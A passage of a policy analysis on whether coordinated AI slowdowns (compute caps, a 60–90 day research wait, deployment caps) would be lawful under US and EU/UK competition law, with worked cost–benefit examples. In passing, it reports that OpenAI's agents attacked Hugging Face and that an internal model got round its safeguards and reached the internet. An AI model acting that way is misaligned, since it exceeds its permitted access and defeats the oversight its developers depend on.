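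A mandate is slow to pass and hard to draft. Felstead saw no sign of one in June, and President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September, asking why industry leaders wanted rules that could bankrupt them. Developers could lobby together for a compulsory 60-day wait, but if they agreed to observe it before it became law, that agreement could be challenged under section 1.

A state might act sooner. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited growers' raisin sales, because the Sherman Act does not stop a state from replacing competition with regulation. Under later decisions, the state must clearly express its policy and actively supervise any private companies that carry it out. A state law that required each developer to wait 60 days and had officials enforce the wait would have a good chance of meeting those conditions, unlike one that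 let developers agree on the waiting period and police it themselves.

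## Checking the agreement against European and British competition law

American developers that agreed to slow down together would also have to comply with European law if their agreement affected customers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits much the same conduct as section 1 of the Sherman Act. But it also lists the conditions under which an agreement that restricts competition is lawful, and benefits such as cleaner air can count towards meeting them. Developers would therefore have a better chance of having a safety defence of a shared limit considered in Europe than in an American court.

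### The prohibition and its four conditions

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A cap on training compute limits technical development, and a freeze on new data centres limits investment.

Some agreements, called restrictions by object, are so likely to harm competition that an authority need not prove any actual effect. In 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their capacity by about a quarter was one of these, even though the industry had too many plants. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that a restriction by object breaks the law even if the parties never carry it out. An agreement to pause only when a model fails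 a test could therefore be unlawful before any model has failed.

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It contains no restriction that is not indispensable to achieving that benefit.
4. It does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

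The companies have to prove that the agreement meets all four conditions. If they fail, the agreement is void, so a developer that broke the limit could argue in court that it owed its partners no penalty. A shared limit that depends on contractual penalties therefore works only if it is lawful. The British Competition Act 1998 contains almost the same prohibition and conditions.

### Rules that serve a legitimate aim

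The Court of Justice has also held that some restrictive rules fall outside Article 101(1). In *Wouters* (2002), Dutch lawyers challenged their bar association's ban on partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that the ban could limit production and technical development, but upheld it because the bar could reasonably think that lawyers needed it to stay independent and keep their clients' secrets.

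*Meca-Medina* (2006) extended this reasoning to sport. Two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive for the steroid nandrolone argued that the doping rules unlawfully excluded them from their profession. The Court held that a restriction is lawful if it is inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. The swimmers lost because they had not shown that the permitted level of nandrolone was too low.

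Developers would find this exception attractive because protecting the public is plainly a legitimate aim, and they would not have to show that their own customers benefited overall. But on 21 December 2023, in three judgments on sport, the Court ruled that the exception does not apply to restrictions by object. In *European Superleague Company*, football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, had threatened to exclude clubs and players that joined a breakaway competition. The Court found that their power to approve or block rival competitions was a restriction by object because it lacked transparent, objective criteria. Such a restriction can be justified only under Article 101(3). The other two judgments concerned similar rules in speed skating and quotas for locally trained footballers. A month later the Court applied the same reasoning to minimum fees set by the Bulgarian bar, so even the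 legal profession, for which it had created the exception, could not use it to protect fixed prices.

A joint cap on training would probably count as a restriction by object, in which case the *Wouters* exception could not apply. The exception may still cover an independent body that sets safety tests, provided it publishes objective criteria and applies them equally to every developer. British courts do not have to follow judgments the Court of Justice has given since the end of 2020, so the older, wider version of the exception might still apply in Britain.

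### Washing machines, coal plants and diesel cars

The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), usually called the CECED decision after the trade association involved, is the best precedent for a shared limit. Manufacturers and importers with more than 95 per cent of the European market for washing machines had agreed to drop their least efficient models, which meant nearly all those graded D or below on the EU's A to G energy label. The agreement eliminated 1,718 of the 2,730 models on offer in 1995, although machines in those grades made up only 10 to 11 per cent of sales in 1997.

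The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that the agreement had the object of restricting competition, because it reduced buyers' choice and would probably raise some prices. It then checked the agreement against the four conditions and granted an exemption.

Raising a machine to grade C added between €6.30 and €60 to its manufacturing cost. Buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months. Since a machine lasted 12 years on average, even a buyer who took 40 months would save about 3.6 times the extra cost over the machine's life. The Commission also put a price on the avoided pollution from power stations, and estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. It added that these benefits would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers saved nothing.

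It also considered three milder measures. Under an average target for the industry, powerful retailers could have kept ordering the inefficient machines. Information campaigns would achieve less because buyers ignore the cost of pollution to other people. The EU's ecolabel rewards the best products but does not remove the worst from the market. As for the fourth condition, the manufacturers still competed on price, brand and performance, and companies outside the agreement could sell whatever they liked.

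The Dutch competition authority, ACM, reached the opposite conclusion about coal in 2013. As part of a national energy agreement, electricity producers planned to close five power stations from the 1980s, with about 10 per cent of Dutch generating capacity. In ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt*, officials estimated that the closures would raise wholesale electricity prices by 0.9 per cent from 2016 to 2021 and cost users €75 million a year. They valued the yearly reduction in pollution as follows:

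| Pollutant | Reduction | Value per kilogram | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |

The total is about €30 million, which left users €45 million a year worse off. ACM did not count the 4.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that the power stations would stop emitting each year, because under the EU's emissions trading system the producers' unused permits would let other companies emit the same amount. Leaving it out decided the outcome, because at €41 a tonne, the lowest price the Commission had used for washing machines, the carbon dioxide would have been worth €193 million a year.

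The producers argued that they would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead, but ACM saw no direct causal link between the two. It also did not resolve uncertain forecasts in the producers' favour, since they had to prove their case. ACM's analysis was not a formal ruling, and it did not assess the last two conditions.

Critics complained that ACM had ignored most of the public benefit. In *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, Don replied for ACM's board that strict conditions stop producers from choosing a public interest themselves and harming their buyers in its name. He wrote that weighing buyers' losses against other people's gains is a political decision that belongs in legislation. The Dutch government then legislated, forcing the closures with efficiency standards that the old plants could not meet.

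The third case resembles the American suit over pollution controls in the 1960s. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and a larger tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go further between refills. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated their tank sizes and the distances between refills. According to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021), they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing on it. Volkswagen was fined €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. The European Commission reduced all the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

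In a letter to the carmakers in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the Commission's competition department also accepted some of their cooperation, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue and joint minimum requirements for parts, which each company remained free to exceed. The carmakers could also prepare a common position on future laws, as long as they did not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market.

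The washing machine manufacturers agreed on a minimum standard, and any of them could still make a better machine. The carmakers in effect agreed on a maximum, which removed the reward for doing better. Washing machine buyers more than recovered any extra cost through savings, while Dutch electricity users would have paid more than twice what they gained. The washing machine manufacturers also notified the Commission of their agreement and gave their sales data to an independent third party, which released only totals. The carmakers exchanged sensitive information directly.

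A training cap has features of all three cases. It resembles the carmakers' agreement because it limits technical development, and the coal agreement because it withholds something customers want. Its defenders could reply that the most capable models are also the most dangerous, so a cap removes the least safe products. That argument is more convincing for a rule that keeps a model off the market until it passes a test. Such a rule sets a minimum standard, and any developer that meets it can compete freely.

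### A joint training cap under the four conditions

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree that for six months none of them will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. To get an exemption, they would first have to prove a benefit. The washing machine decision helps them, because the Commission treated avoided pollution as economic progress. But in that case the Commission could multiply tonnes of pollution by an established price per tonne, and nobody has an established figure for how much six months of delay reduces the risk from AI. Galli and Santoni (2026) find that the evidence requirements of Article 101(3) still constrain even environmental agreements, for which the data are much better.

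The three developers would have a stronger case if they limited the cap to a danger they could document. If a test had just shown that a model had dangerous hacking skills, they could estimate the damage it might do and show what they would fix in six months. They would also have to show that the danger would not move elsewhere, as the carbon dioxide did in the coal case. If a fourth developer trained an equally dangerous model in the meantime, an authority could reasonably conclude that the cap had little benefit.

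#### Benefits to people who are not customers

The second condition is the hardest, because most of the people a cap might protect buy nothing from the developers. Suppose the three developers have 20 million paying subscribers in the EU, and six months without a better model costs each subscriber €12. Suppose also that a disaster would cost each of the EU's 450 million residents €10,000 on average, and that the cap lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth €10 a person.

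| Whose losses and benefits count | Loss | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers only | €240 million | €200 million | Fails |
| Subscribers' losses, all residents' benefits | €240 million | €4.5 billion | Passes |
| Subscribers and 200 million free users, who lose €6 each | €1.44 billion | €2.2 billion | Passes |

On the same facts about the danger, the cap's benefits fall a sixth short of what the test requires or reach almost nineteen times that amount, depending on whose benefits count. The last row matters because so many people now use AI without paying. If an authority treated free and paid versions as one market, the customers would include a large part of the population, so their interests would be closer to the public's.

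The nearest official guidance is the chapter on sustainability agreements that the European Commission added in 2023 to its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. According to Slaughter and May, the chapter defines sustainability broadly enough to cover economic and social development, including human rights, so an agreement on AI safety might fit. But the guidelines count a benefit to society only to the extent that customers in the affected market share it. *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) concludes that benefits outside that market play "a very minor role". This is stricter than the Commission's own remark about washing machines. A column published by PYMNTS (2023) complained that the guidelines leave it unclear how far collective benefits count and seem to impose a heavy burden of proof.

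On this approach, only the subscribers' €200 million would count in the example, and the cap would fail by €2 a person. But the guidelines also count the value that customers place on a product's effects on others, so the cap would pass if a sound survey showed that the average subscriber would pay at least €2 to protect people who don't use AI. Developers would need evidence of this, and survey answers about rare disasters are known to be unreliable.

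Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is more generous, but only for agreements that combat climate change. Its *Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) normally requires the benefits to purchasers to outweigh the harm to them. For climate change agreements, however, the CMA will count "the totality of the climate change benefits to all UK consumers" (quoted in Sidley's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Publishes Green Agreements Guidance*, 2023). Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes final Green Agreements Guidance* reports that the CMA justifies this by the exceptional nature of the harm from climate change.

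Developers could argue that a catastrophe caused by AI would be just as exceptional. The analogy is reasonable, but the CMA made its exception for a danger that governments and scientists had already agreed on and measured. The exception includes benefits to everyone in the country, but it does not mention AI. The definition in the European guidance is wide enough to cover AI safety, but benefits to too few people count under that guidance. Neither authority is known to have published an equivalent for AI safety agreements.

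#### Whether the cap is indispensable

The developers would next have to show that they could not get the same benefit separately, and that each term of the agreement was necessary. The 2023 guidelines help with the first point. Murray (2023) notes in *Setting A Standard for Sustainability Guidance* that, under the guidelines, cooperation may be a way to fix market failures that regulation has left in place. Conventus Law adds that cooperation can be indispensable if it achieves a goal sooner or to a greater extent.

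The training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic each made alone in 2026 would weaken the case for a short cap more than the case for a six-month one. The three developers also could not justify an agreement by citing safeguards that the AI Act already requires of them. They would have to identify a danger that remains even after everyone has complied with the Act.

An authority would then look at the terms. It could ask why the cap was 10²⁶ FLOP and not higher, why it applied to models that had passed every test, and why six months were necessary when the safety work might take four. The washing machine decision suggests how to answer well, because the Commission named each alternative and explained why it would fail. Developers should do the same for compulsory testing, a shorter cap, and a pause that stops only the developer whose model is dangerous.

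#### Whether any competition is left

Under the EU guidelines, the parties must continue to compete on at least one parameter, such as price or quality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission’s Revised Horizontal Guidelines*. Developers under a training cap could still compete on price, speed, reliability and safety, and on who gets the most capability out of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap on measured capability would leave much less room for competition, because frontier developers compete mainly on quality. Developers can gain capability under a compute cap by improving their methods, which makes the cap weaker as a safety measure but helps it meet this condition.

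Coverage creates a similar conflict, because a limit protects the public best if every frontier developer joins, but customers then can't buy a more capable model elsewhere. Near-total coverage did not rule out the washing machine agreement, since about 90 per cent of sales were of machines it did not affect. A training cap, by contrast, would affect every developer's next flagship model.

A time limit would strengthen the case for an exemption. LexBlog reports that under the British guidance, an agreement that eliminates competition for a limited period can still qualify for an exemption. Travers Smith explains that the purpose must be to foster a more sustainable and competitive market in the longer term. A six-month cap with a fixed end could meet that condition if the developers started again on roughly equal terms, but a cap that the parties could keep renewing by themselves would not.

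On these facts the cap would probably fail in the EU, mainly because of the second condition and the quality of the evidence for the first. A shorter pause after a failed test has a better chance, because its benefit is easier to prove and it leaves developers of safe models free to compete.

### Cooperation that European law already allows

Most cooperation on safety does not need an exemption that generous. Hua and Belfield (2021), a competition lawyer and a researcher on catastrophic risk, examined 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. Some were for the near term, such as exchanging information, monitoring one another and setting standards. Others were for a time when AI is as transformative as the industrial revolution, such as OpenAI's promise to assist a rival project and a "windfall clause" under which companies would share extraordinary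 profits.

Hua and Belfield concluded that careful design should keep these strategies from raising serious concerns. They still took the law seriously, because it applies to any foreign company with customers in the EU and allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion. Private claims can be larger. Hua and Belfield cite a £14 billion British claim against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers, although the parties later settled it for £200 million.

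A few months after they wrote, the carmakers' fines showed that the Commission would punish a cartel purely for holding back technology. The 2023 guidelines then gave companies a clearer way to argue for collective benefits, while the *Superleague* judgment removed the easier defence for restrictions by object. The AI Act, which was only a proposal in 2021, became law in 2024 and now regulates some of what voluntary agreements might have covered. Their optimism is still well founded for joint testing and incident reports, but not for a cap on training, which restricts competition much more directly.

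Developers can no longer get a formal exemption by notifying the Commission, as the washing machine manufacturers did. Since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the four conditions. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance, but Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* points out that the Commission, unlike the Dutch authority, does not promise not to fine initiatives it has informally approved. The CMA has an "open-door policy" for environmental proposals, but an AI agreement would not obviously qualify. Developers should ask both authorities before they sign, because a restriction by object can be illegal from the day they agree to it.

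## Two worked assessments: the 2026 pacing plan and a cap on deployment

Amodei's pacing plan combines measures that Anthropic has already taken, laws that it wants Congress to pass, and agreements that nobody has yet negotiated. Each part must be judged separately, so an assessor should sort them before applying any test.

### What Amodei proposes and what Anthropic has done

Two developments persuaded Amodei to publish his September essay. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

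1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

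The steps need not happen in this order, and he expects some to be much harder than others. Only the first was a commitment, and it bound only Anthropic.

In November Amodei outlined a federal law with five principles. Parekh notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
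2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government paces the frontier as a whole.

The fourth principle is the most specific. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes AI's role in AI research as a spectrum. It runs from routine jobs that developers have given models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks no company should attempt. To draw a line between the two, he would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would start at "perhaps 60 to 90 days", and a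 qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he offers two methods for the fifth principle. The government could limit the computing power that developers use for AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of more capable models until their safeguards catch up. He prefers the second method and suggests that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause is warranted.

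Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this outline on its own. Besides the measures already described, it limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

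| Part of the plan | Standing at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Commitment, already under way |
| 14-day wait before a new Anthropic model helps to improve later ones | Experiment that Anthropic may lengthen |
| Delay to Anthropic's next pre-training run, from November to January | Decision already taken, which Anthropic may extend |
| Pause in the general release of new Anthropic models | In force until the company judges its misuse classifiers good enough |
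| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer | Proposal to Congress |
| Compulsory risk assessments, testing and evaluators, and power to block models | Proposal to Congress |
| Limits on the pace of the whole frontier | Proposal, with the method still open |
| Coordination with China on pace | Aspiration |

### What the other companies have agreed to

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips developers use for training, dissented. Those endorsements could not have covered the 60-day wait, which Amodei proposed only in November.

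In November, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI surpasses human intelligence, along with shared safety standards, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet. The two companies agree on slowing down but have not yet proposed the same limit. OpenAI's proposal would limit capability, while the other would require a wait before research use. A developer could stay within the capability limit while using its newest model for research from the first day, or observe the wait while training models of any capability.

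Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia did sign one common text, the White House accord of 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
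2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that laws might eventually codify the measures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Sacks's post as declaring the mission accomplished. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

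The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Paris Call contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither the Paris Call nor the accord requires anyone to slow down.

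### Which parts need an agreement at all

Most of the plan fails the first test because a developer can carry it out alone, as Anthropic has shown. A law may be justified to make unwilling companies adopt these measures, but competitors have no reason to make a pact about them.

The pre-training delay is a harder case. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. If investors had expected the delay to lose many customers, the shares should have fallen. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, but it does not support the claim that a six-week delay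 alone is ruinous.

The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training a group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader defended the company's refusal to stop completely, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if a fast race has an 80 per cent chance of ending well with Anthropic in front and only 60 per cent with someone else in front. This is another version of the argument that a more reckless rival would take the lead, and it is just as easy to abuse.

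Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic helps create the pressure it describes, because racing to superintelligence to set a good example leads others to copy both the example and the race. He also doubts Amodei's evidence from recruitment, since candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit may name whichever responsible practice they think Anthropic values. When Anthropic first floated a coordinated pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider it a genuine call to slow down. The November measures partly address his doubt, because some of them delay products and take senior people away from building models.

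The remaining part of the plan is the wait of 60 to 90 days. The earlier argument that developers cannot accept delays of months on their own is reasonable though unproven, so the wait passes, as does any months-long limit on the whole frontier.

### Whether the wait limits the right thing

The wait restricts researchers to older models, which makes it suited to Amodei's main fear, runaway AI research. Like AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month rule, it also becomes stricter as progress accelerates. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 60-day wait keeps researchers about 2.3 points behind the newest model. If progress became three times as fast, they would be about seven points behind.

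The wording needs work, because the wait would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. If the law treated a gain of four points as significant, a developer could release four updates that each gained two points and advance by eight without ever having to wait. Lifland and his colleagues assumed a wait for every incremental improvement when they estimated the wait's effect, an assumption he calls generous. The law could close the gap by measuring each model against the last one that had completed its wait.

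It is too early to judge the fifth principle, which could become a cap on research compute or a power to stop models with inadequate safeguards. AI Futures Project wants the cap, mainly because it doubts that anyone can yet tell which safeguards are adequate. Amodei is right that a cap does not reward developers for making their models safer. A sensible compromise is to cap research compute first and, once evaluators trust the agreed safety tests, raise the cap for developers that pass them. OpenAI's ceiling on intelligence has the same problem as Amodei's threshold, since both need a measure of capability that companies cannot easily game. Amodei has credited OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text.

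### What a developer would gain by cheating

A developer that breaks the wait uses its new model for research while its rivals use older ones. If the new model makes research 10 per cent faster than the old one does, a single 60-day breach puts the developer only about six days ahead. Breaking the wait for every model is more tempting. Gould and Bostock estimate that a developer that ignored a 60-day wait throughout might reach superintelligence about 126 days before rivals that complied. That lead could decide which company finishes first if they are a few months apart.

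Whether cheating is deterred therefore depends on how soon the other developers find out. Evaluators with access to usage logs might need a month. Under the invented profits used earlier for a cheat that keeps a lasting lead, a one-month lag deters cheating unless cheating brings in at least about 38 a quarter, nearly four times the honest profit. With a one-year lag, that threshold falls to 12.

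The wait passes this test if evaluators with that access work inside every developer it binds. It would fail today, because only Anthropic has committed to this. The outside auditor in the White House accord checks whether a company's safety controls work, which does not require reading logs of what researchers recently did with a new model. The law should also fine developers that cheat.

### Whether it binds everyone equally

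The wait would heavily burden Anthropic itself, unlike the compulsory tests and evaluators that Karpf criticised. It would also affect Google. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's latest leap to self-improvement. The wait therefore protects its author's position less than a percentage cap on growth would.

The law should forbid every frontier developer, including those that didn't build the model, to use it for AI research until the wait ends. If the rule bound only the company that made the model, Meta could buy access to a new Claude on its release day and use it for AI research while Anthropic was still waiting.

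Amodei estimates that the United States leads China by six to twelve months at most. The earlier calculation that a 60-day wait would use up four months of that lead every year assumed that each wait postponed the next model by its full length. If the total delay is only about four months, as Gould and Bostock estimate, the United States could wait without losing its lead, even if China never joined.

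The wait is tolerable because it is mild, but it is also too mild to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. It would probably require a longer one, since in the simulation the first 14 days of waiting already produce 37 of the 126 days of delay. A year's delay would use up the whole American lead, or be twice as long as that lead. Lifland's main criticism is that only an agreement with China could provide the many years he thinks necessary, while Amodei writes as though a domestic slowdown might be enough.

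### Whether the delay is worth its cost

The wait would harm customers less than its length suggests, because they could use a new model as soon as the developer released it. Their only loss would be that later models would arrive more slowly, and most of that delay comes near the end, when AI does most of the research.

In the earlier invented example, a 126-day delay had to lower the chance of disaster by about 0.4 percentage points to break even. It would lower the chance by 2.3 points at the rate of safety progress that illustrated Amodei's view and by 0.7 points at the rate that illustrated Lifland's, so it would more than break even on either view.

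The plan fails in the earlier example of a $500 billion botnet attack, where it would have to lower the chance of the attack by more than 8 percentage points. People who expect damage on that scale, and nothing worse, have good reason to say that the plan goes too far. They can also object that it lets officials stop a company from training a model and lengthen the wait without a stated maximum, and that a government could use both powers to punish a company. The administration says it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, and the vice president repeated this on the day of the accord, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Because these powers could be misused, the administrative process that Amodei wants for blocking models should also cover lengthening the wait, with a maximum in the statute and a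 fresh decision for each extension.

Critics on the other side think the plan does far too little. Mowshowitz says Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk very small, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. His approach has a better chance of preventing the worst outcome if such a deal is possible, but if it is not, the pause uses up part of the lead that the United States would later need to go slowly.

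An assessor can approve the short wait without settling the two sides' dispute over how much delay is enough, because it does not prevent a longer one. Lifland himself calls 60 to 90 days a good first step and considers Anthropic's 14-day experiment useful practice.

Anthropic has given some evidence of how it will use the time by moving staff to safety and security work. The other developers should have to show similar figures before anyone credits them with a safety benefit.

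### Whether the terms would work

The wait has unusually clear terms for a limit on AI. It starts when a developer finishes training a model and ends on a fixed day, so nobody has to decide whether the model has become safe. Disputes will mostly be about when training is finished, since developers keep adjusting a model for months, and about which research counts as exempt safety or security work. For a different limit, AI Futures Project proposed requiring developers to publish such research. The same rule here would make the exemption less useful to a developer trying to cheat.

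Anthropic's training delay and release pause have weaker terms, since both end when the company is satisfied with its own progress. Its embedded evaluators could at least determine whether the six-week delay was real by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with its computing clusters' activity in December.

The power to block models has the vaguest terms, because it depends on a finding that a risk is unacceptable. Lifland expects fierce arguments over such findings but still prefers them to letting companies judge the dangers of their own products. His argument supports giving the power to an agency, but not a private agreement with the same test, because rivals would then rule on one another's launches.

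### Whether the plan is lawful

Anthropic's unilateral steps, joint lobbying for the five principles and compliance with a statutory waiting period all carry little antitrust risk. If developers privately agreed to observe the 60-day wait before Congress required it, they would invite a lawsuit like the subscribers', and in Europe their agreement would have to meet all four conditions for an exemption.

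The regular meetings under the White House accord need care for the same reason. The companies can use them to compare test methods and security controls. If they also discuss when each will release its next model, a plaintiff could use the record of when and where they met, and who attended, as evidence against them.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let Congress override state frontier safety law only on the specific points a federal statute covers. A state could therefore impose the wait first if Congress is slow.

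The second step of the September essay, in which companies agree on limits among themselves, is therefore the least defensible part of the plan if it remains a private agreement. A pact to wait among three or four companies is legally dangerous and, until all of them admit evaluators, too easy to break. The wait deserves support if a statute requires it, covers small improvements cumulatively, binds rivals that buy access, puts evaluators in every frontier developer and punishes breaches.

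### A cap on computing power for customers

Suppose instead that four developers agree that none of them will use more computing power to run models for customers than it used last year. They say that fewer running copies mean less fraud, fewer cyberattacks and a gentler effect on jobs.

Last year's computing power lets each of them serve 100 million subscribers, and serving a subscriber costs $15 a month. Demand has grown since then. At $20 a month 600 million people would subscribe, and each extra dollar on the price drives away 20 million. (The example ignores improvements in efficiency, which would loosen the cap.)

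If the developers compete, each serves 150 million people at $20 and makes a profit of $750 million a month. The cap allows only 400 million users in total, and the developers can fill those places at $30. Each developer then serves a third fewer people, but its monthly profit doubles to $1.5 billion.

The 400 million who still subscribe together pay $4 billion a month more. The other 200 million lose a service that was worth, on average, $5 a month more to them than its price, or $1 billion a month in total. Customers are therefore $5 billion a month worse off and the developers $3 billion better off, a net loss of $2 billion a month.

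The developers could promise to keep the price at $20, but then customers would have to wait. If a developer's machines can complete 100,000 tasks an hour and customers send 150,000, the backlog grows by 50,000 an hour and reaches 400,000 by the end of an eight-hour working day. The last customer then waits four hours. Developers would soon offer to let people skip the queue for a fee, which would in effect raise the price.

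The main fault of this cap is that the developers would want it even if it protected nobody. If an assessor assumes that AI is perfectly safe and recalculates the profits, each developer still makes $1.5 billion with the cap, compared with $750 million without it.

The cap is also suspiciously easy to keep. A developer that cheated by doubling its service to 200 million subscribers would push the price down to $25 and earn $2 billion a month, while each honest rival's profit fell to $1 billion. By the earlier formula, the threshold is (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 0.75), or 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9 a quarter, the agreement would hold even if the others took two years to notice the cheating, and the fall in price from $30 would alert them much sooner. A safety limit normally needs inspectors because developers give something up by keeping it, but the sacrifice under this cap falls on customers,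 and the developers can police one another by watching the price.

The benefit to the public is doubtful. A criminal who makes thousands of dollars from fraud will pay $30 as readily as $20, so the higher price mostly drives away people with harmless uses and little money. If the danger is an attack costing $500 billion, the net loss of $24 billion a year is justified only if the cap lowers the yearly chance of the attack by at least 4.8 percentage points. Developers outside the agreement, who might have weaker safeguards, would also gladly serve the 200 million people it turned away.

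Like any limit that applies only to outside use, the cap can also increase the danger inside the companies. Suppose a developer uses as much computing power for research as it needs to serve 100 million subscribers. If the cap stops it from adding another 50 million, it could use the chips it had planned for them to do 50% more research.

Finally, the cap freezes each company's market share at last year's level, no matter how much better one product becomes. American courts would probably condemn the agreement without hearing the safety argument, because it simply limits output and isn't part of a larger joint project. European authorities would treat it as a restriction by object, and the developers could hardly show that customers got a fair share of the benefit. After one year, the overcharge alone would be $48 billion, or $144 billion after an American court tripled it.

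### How to rescue it

The most useful change is to reverse the rule, so that the developers limit the computing power they use for automated AI research and leave service to customers unlimited. Suppose each developer moves enough chips from research to serve another 10 million subscribers. The price then has to fall to $18 to fill 640 million places.

| | Competition | Cap on service to customers | Cap on automated research |
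|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 600 million | 400 million | 640 million |
| Price a month | $20 | $30 | $18 |
| Each developer's monthly profit | $750 million | $1.5 billion | $480 million |
| Customers' immediate gain or loss a month | – | $5 billion loss | $1.2 billion gain |
| Computing power for research | As planned | Probably more | Less |

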